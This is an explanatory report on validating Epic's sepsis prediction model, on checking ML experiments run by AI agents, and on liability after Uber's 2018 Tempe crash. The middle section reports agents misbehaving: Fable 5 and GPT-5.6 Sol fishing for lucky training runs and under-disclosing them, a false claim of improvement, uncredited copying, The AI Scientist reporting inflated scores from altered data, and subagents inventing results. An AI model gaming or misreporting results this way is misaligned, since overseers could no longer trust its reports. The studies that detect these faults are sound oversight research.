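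The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours of each other.

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUC does not depend on which threshold a hospital uses. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

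Michigan Medicine sent alerts at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold, the stays divided as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients for each real case, even if they responded only to the first alert on each patient.

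Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 38 patients for each one an alert might have helped. At ten minutes per patient, checking those 38 would take more than six hours. A hospital could reasonably think this worthwhile, since untreated sepsis is often fatal, but only if it has the staff.

### Epic's reply and the argument about timing

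Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it called the study's configuration hypothetical and said the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It said a low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one. It also said staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

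However, Michigan Medicine was actually using the threshold of 6, which a committee there had chosen from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, as Epic said, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, since administrators at each hospital could see the full formula. But a hospital cannot tell from the formula alone how often the model is right about its patients; someone has to compare the scores with what happened to those patients.

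The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. According to Singh, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

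Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing of the model's predictions matters. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
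| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and an alert would then give the doctor no new information. Part of the decline also occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders got worse too, falling from 0.60 to 0.51.

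Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a recall of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced an alert based on the model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would fall even without any benefit from the model.

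### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Doctors from several health care organisations helped Epic choose Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage, to replace billing codes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each hospital system can train it on data from its own past patients.

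Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own results, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

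| Health system | Threshold | AUC | Precision | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

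The last column shows patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores in that situation, so the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as misses lowers recall at Michigan from 60% to 42%. That count is harsh, since there is little time to warn of sepsis in a patient who arrives with it, but a hospital that expects the alert to cover everyone should know about this gap in coverage.

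Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a silent trial in which the software stored scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to staff. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. At the threshold with the best balance under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one flag in nine was correct.

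The result also depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once, using their highest score, but only 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. The first figure is more useful to a hospital that wants a watch list of patients, and the second is more useful to one that wants to know whether a particular alert deserves attention now.

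According to Epic's figures for August 2025, 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Why a model is hard to judge once doctors use it

A successful warning can make a model look wrong. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of septic shock for each of 100 patients. Without treatment, about 30 would go into shock, but staff see the warnings, treat the patients early and prevent 12 of those cases. An analyst comparing the 30 predicted cases with the 18 that occurred would conclude that the model overestimates risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". If the hospital then retrained the model on these patients, it could learn that they had been at low risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the more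 general point that a model may no longer be accurate once people act on its predictions.

The bias can also favour the model. Sepsis-3 treats a doctor's order for cultures and antibiotics as part of the evidence for an infection. An alert may prompt those orders, and it then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

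A silent trial avoids both problems, though only until the alerts go live. After that, a hospital could withhold a random share of alerts, as some companies do with other models' predictions, but few hospitals would want to withhold a sepsis warning.

Outcomes also arrive late. Staff may not know for days whether a patient had sepsis, and deaths take longer to count. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome instead, such as survival at five days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This gives an earlier warning, though not as early as a drift alarm, and it can miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

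An alert helps only if someone responds. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). If a model catches 60 of every 100 sepsis cases and staff respond to a random 13% of its alerts, they respond to about eight of the 100. Staff may choose better than randomly, but so many alerts are false alarms that it is hard to know which to open.

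Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones about a patient for, say, eight hours after the first, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that with the new version, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. They suggest that a nurse screen the flagged patients, or that staff do so in a team meeting, before anyone starts treatment.

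An alert's design may matter as much as its accuracy. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped Johns Hopkins develop a rival system called TREWS, and a study at several sites linked it to fewer deaths and faster antibiotics. TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data and in the support that hospitals gave it, so its better results may not be due to the clinicians' involvement.

### Which hospitals test their models

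An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that hospitals need data scientists who can check models on local patients, just as they have clinicians who adapt national guidelines. Few checks have been published. TechTarget (2026) reports that researchers at Northwell Health searched for outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies covering 34 sites.

Hospitals may run tests without publishing them, but surveys give some idea of how many run them. University of Minnesota School of Public Health researchers reported in January 2025 that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The US government's health technology office, ASTP/ONC, published results from the 2024 survey in September 2025. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used such models. Of these hospitals, 82% had tested at least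 a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most.

The averages conceal large differences. The rates below appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| For-profit | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 48% |
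| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 80% | 63% |
| Customer of another vendor | 52% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among members of hospital systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that bought models, probably because they already employed people who could do the testing.

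These figures may make the hospitals' testing look better than it is. Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey, usually through the head of information technology, and a hospital that tested a model could say so whatever the result. Hospitals could also count tests on data from the wider health system, so a small hospital could answer yes because a larger one in its group had run the test. Such a test may not show how well the model works at the small hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the first version of the sepsis model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more other illnesses or more cancer. The American Hospital Association (2026) has included questions about AI in this year's survey too.

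### Dividing the work between vendor, hospital and clinician

With the sepsis model, the people who could see a fault often could not repair it.

| | Could see | Could change |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | The design, the training data and results from its development sites | The formula, the inputs and the definition of sepsis |
| Hospital | The formula, and scores and outcomes for its own patients | The threshold, who received alerts and whether to use the model; with version 2, the training data |
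| Clinician | One patient's score and condition | The care of that patient |

At the precision measured at Michigan, a nurse who responded to 16 alerts would find about two real cases, but could not tell from so few patients whether the model was performing as Epic had promised. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population. The hospital could, but only if it collected the results. Most of the hospitals in the 2024 survey named several groups as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Hospitals also did not necessarily learn of failures elsewhere. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI causes a patient to miss appropriate care.

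The second version moved some of the work to hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings, while the hospital group matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. Local training probably helps accuracy, but each organisation then runs a slightly different model, so Epic's published results no longer describe any of them exactly.

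The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such changes in advance for AI products it regulates as medical devices. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with its application to sell a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of the changes' effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), changes outside the plan may still need one. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

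Many hospital models fall outside this system. MedTech Dive reports that the study of the 2023 survey could not determine how many of the models in use were regulated devices. The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool years after Epic's model had spread to hundreds of hospitals, and that tool was a different product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on each hospital's records, provided the retrained model caught 60% of cases with at least 20% precision on recent patients. Changing the definition of sepsis would require a new application. The manufacturer would write the test, the FDA would review it, and the hospital would supply the patients' outcomes. Michigan, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, would have failed this test with 13% precision and kept the old model, which was worse on every measure. The plan would therefore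 also need a comparison of the new version with the one it replaces.

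## Checking machine-learning experiments run by AI agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to run a machine-learning experiment often has no independent evidence to check the result against. The agent writes the training code, chooses the test, runs the experiment and reports the result, so the new method and the evidence that it works come from the same source. Hospitals, by contrast, could check Epic's sepsis alert against what happened to their own patients.

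Suppose an analyst at the property marketplace asks an agent to improve the price model, and the agent reports that the average error has fallen from 6% to 5%. The model may be better, but the agent may also have tested it on homes that are easy to value, included the test homes in the training data, switched to a measure that gives a lower error, or reported the best of 50 attempts. An analyst who had done the work by hand would know which of these had happened, but the agent's report looks the same in every case.

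Agents already do much of this work at Anthropic. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, though coding is only part of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings of AI work by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure measures how closely people checked the results.

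Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 45 agents in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

### Four faults a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research question into a finished paper. They invented a puzzle neither system could have encountered before, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They then set up a separate test for each of four faults.

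| Fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of undisclosed difficulty and ask for four | With earlier best scores on view, 47% of The AI Scientist's choices were easy datasets, against 18% without them; Agent Laboratory took the first four listed in 82% of runs |
| Data leakage (using test data in training) | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | No leakage, but some runs used smaller or invented datasets |
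| Misusing metrics | Offer two equally valid measures and add errors that lower one of them | No preference for the flattering measure, but the order of the list affected the choice |
| Selecting results by test score | Reverse the test scores of five finished experiments | Both systems' choices shifted towards the high test scores |

Even a model that has learned the true rule will disagree with the flipped labels, so a score far above the limit means something is wrong. The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had cut down or replaced the supplied data rather than trained on the test answers. Its papers sometimes did not mention this, so a reader would have seen only an excellent score.

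For the last test, the researchers took five experiments with a clear order from best to worst and reversed the order of only their test scores. Before the change, The AI Scientist picked the best experiment in 82% of trials and never picked the worst. Afterwards, it picked the original best in 31.5% and the original worst in 49%. Once the test score has influenced the choice, it no longer fairly measures how the chosen model will do on new data. This is true even though a model that does well in training and badly on the test may have memorised its training data.

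Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language model reviewer could detect the faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of them faulty, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code too.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Recall | 47% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, perhaps partly because the researchers had created leakage cases by editing the code and logs, and planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones.

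A reviewer with access to the logs and code still raises many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, this reviewer would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so only about 22% of the flagged projects would be faulty. For the reviewer with only the paper, the figure would be about 11%, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random. The study didn't test human reviewers, who might do better but would take far longer to read the logs.

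### The best of many runs

An agent can inflate a result by selecting the best of many, even if its code is correct and every number it reports is real. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and an agent trains 20 new versions that are no better and tests each on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points, so some versions score above 70% by luck.

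If chance affects each version independently, the highest of 20 scores will average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The agent can then report 72.7%, an apparent gain of 2.7 points.

| Versions tried | Average best score | Winner's average score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 70.0% |

In practice, versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, which usually makes the inflation smaller.

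To expose this, someone can test the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. The winner's luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 70% again. The new test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real gain from chance. With 1,000 questions, a real gain of 2.7 points is less than two standard errors and could be mistaken for chance. With 4,000, the standard error halves, so the same gain is almost four standard errors.

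It is fine to pick the version that scores highest, but it is a mistake to quote the score used to pick it. A fresh test is also no longer fresh if the agent sees the result, trains 20 more versions and tries those on the same questions. Someone therefore has to keep the questions where the agent can't read them, and the log has to include how many versions the agent tried.

### Epoch's test of inventing a training method

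Two leading models inflated their results in this way in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a way to improve a model after pretraining. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that paper, and neither had internet access.

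Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain when judged generously. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure was 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the task's terms. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated near-identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they could not tell how much of it was deliberate. The write-ups also described supposedly new techniques in detail without making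 clear that these had little effect or already existed.

Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it. The researchers could tell because Astra had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, a search visible only in the log.

This was one task, and newer models may do better on others. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

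### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

Some faults are hard to find even with the code and logs, because the code works and the report is honest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper, with $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original researchers gave one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

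The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They fixed faulty GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. They dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims.

The agents lacked judgement about which evidence would settle the question. One agent had to design a detector for changes in the data given to a type of model for tabular data. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small or artificial tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap". Someone checking the code would have found that the experiments ran correctly, but recognising that they could not support the conclusion required knowledge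 of the subject.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Checks between agents caught some plain errors. The main agent in each run could delegate work to other agents and had instructions to double-check it. The researchers found five cases in which the other agents had invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

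The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The study's organisers disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. The graders had spent months on the questions, and most teams using agents won't have a reviewer like that for every experiment.

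### How much people can review

Many agents ask a person to approve their actions as they work. Claude Code long did this by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which interrupts users less often, the default on several plans, and says the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested.

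A 97% approval rate could mean that users are careless, or that they are attentive and 97% of the requests are harmless. To tell the difference, Anthropic would need to know how many of the harmful requests users reject.

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each step and interrupt it more often, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that they were watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

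Approving or interrupting an agent's actions does little to check its experiments. A person who lets an agent run a training script has agreed that the script is safe to run, but they may not know which data the script tests on, or that this run is the agent's twentieth attempt.

Code review comes closer, because a colleague reads the change before it becomes part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The company had roughly succeeded by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

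| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% while the total number of changes more than tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes, and about 99 had no human review.

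The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects. It would be especially weak for machine-learning experiments, because a program that tests on the wrong data may run without errors, and then nobody would have a reason to reverse it.

Evidence from AI research code is mixed on whether people review AI-assisted work less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the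 rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

AI reviewers can do some of the reading, but they also create work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code.

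People therefore have to choose what to check. Suppose agents finish 40 experiments a week, four of them seriously flawed, and a researcher has time to examine five. Five chosen at random will include at least one flawed experiment only 43% of the time. Starting with the highest-scoring experiments makes more sense, because inflated results are concentrated there and people are most likely to act on high scores. Software can also run a fresh test on every winner without anyone reading a log. But the researcher should also look at a few failed experiments, since an agent may have dropped a good idea after a weak test, and nobody would otherwise notice.

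### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Dividing an experiment among several agents can leave parts of it that no agent is responsible for. People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

In one task, agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Because 28 patients had sepsis, it had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, even perfect choices would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

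The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The team's program had lower recall, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less with two other models. Some of this gap reflects a different trade-off, since a program that treats fewer patients also costs less, but the teams had often not examined that trade-off. Their agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the code.

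Across the five models, a single agent's recall was 24 points higher than a team's. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to four points. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation, although the adjustment relied on another Claude model to judge from the transcripts whether each step had happened.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, worked better. This raised recall by 26 points on average, but the effect varied across models. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out, before the work began, what the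 whole system had to achieve. This combination raised recall by 32 points.

A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A large gap on one task therefore did not predict a large gap on the other. The lead and the document together nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, but testing and fixing consistently explained part of the difference only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

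## Who was held responsible: the Tempe crash and a Tesla verdict

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, a program became safer when one agent was responsible for all of it and could change any file. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of employees supervising each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. That employee could take over the driving but had no say in how the car worked. On 18 March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only one person, Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat.

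The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents to prevent more of them. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The last six seconds

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo. It was travelling at 44 mph at night on a road with working street lights.

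| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
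| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software held back from braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked steadily across the road, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

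The software did not brake hard even when it detected the danger. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking too abruptly. In an emergency, the software waited one second, without alerting the driver, to check that the hazard was real and to let the driver take over. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

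A rough calculation shows the effect of these limits. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled that limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

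Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for most of those six seconds. The NTSB found that she looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

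### Protections that Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber turned both off whenever its software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and the pedestrian moving in 20 slightly different ways. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar and kept Volvo's system on.

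The second employee had sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), some employees say they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. One operator in Pittsburgh used a phone to take a photo on their first day working alone. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to put a second person back in each car.

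Uber could have used the driver-facing camera in each car to check on its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Most checks followed a report from a colleague, so that number is a poor measure of how common the problem was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez. If she had looked down as often on earlier trips, a supervisor would have noticed within a few minutes of video.

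### The Board's causes and the legal outcomes

The NTSB separates the probable cause of a crash from the factors that contributed to it.

| Cause or factor | Legal outcome |
|---|---|
| Probable cause: Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency | No criminal charge; a private settlement with Herzberg's family |
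| Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently | Herzberg's family sued the state and the city of Tempe |
| Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk | None |

Uber settled eleven days after the crash (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The terms are secret, and the settlement meant no jury would decide how much of the fault was Uber's. A year later, Herzberg's husband and daughter sued Tempe and Arizona, according to the Phoenix radio station KTAR.

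Yavapai County decided not to prosecute Uber. It had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with the company. In a one-page letter, the county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended that the police get an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. From then on, the criminal case focused on Vasquez.

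The NTSB's findings suggest some reasons why a case against the operator was easier to bring than one against Uber. Arizona forbids drivers to watch a screen while driving, Uber had banned phones, and a camera had recorded where she was looking. Uber's decisions broke no comparable rule. Federal standards did not require the emergency braking that Uber had turned off, federal guidance on testing was voluntary, and Arizona let companies test without applying for permission if a person was in the car. Many employees had also contributed to Uber's decisions, over several months and for different technical and business reasons. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. These circumstances may have made it harder to identify one manager who had knowingly accepted the risk.

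### The case that Vasquez neglected a clear duty

The prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Plenty of evidence supports this view. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. She knew the car was experimental, and she could take control instantly by braking or steering. Uber could not watch the road for her, and Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez doing so.

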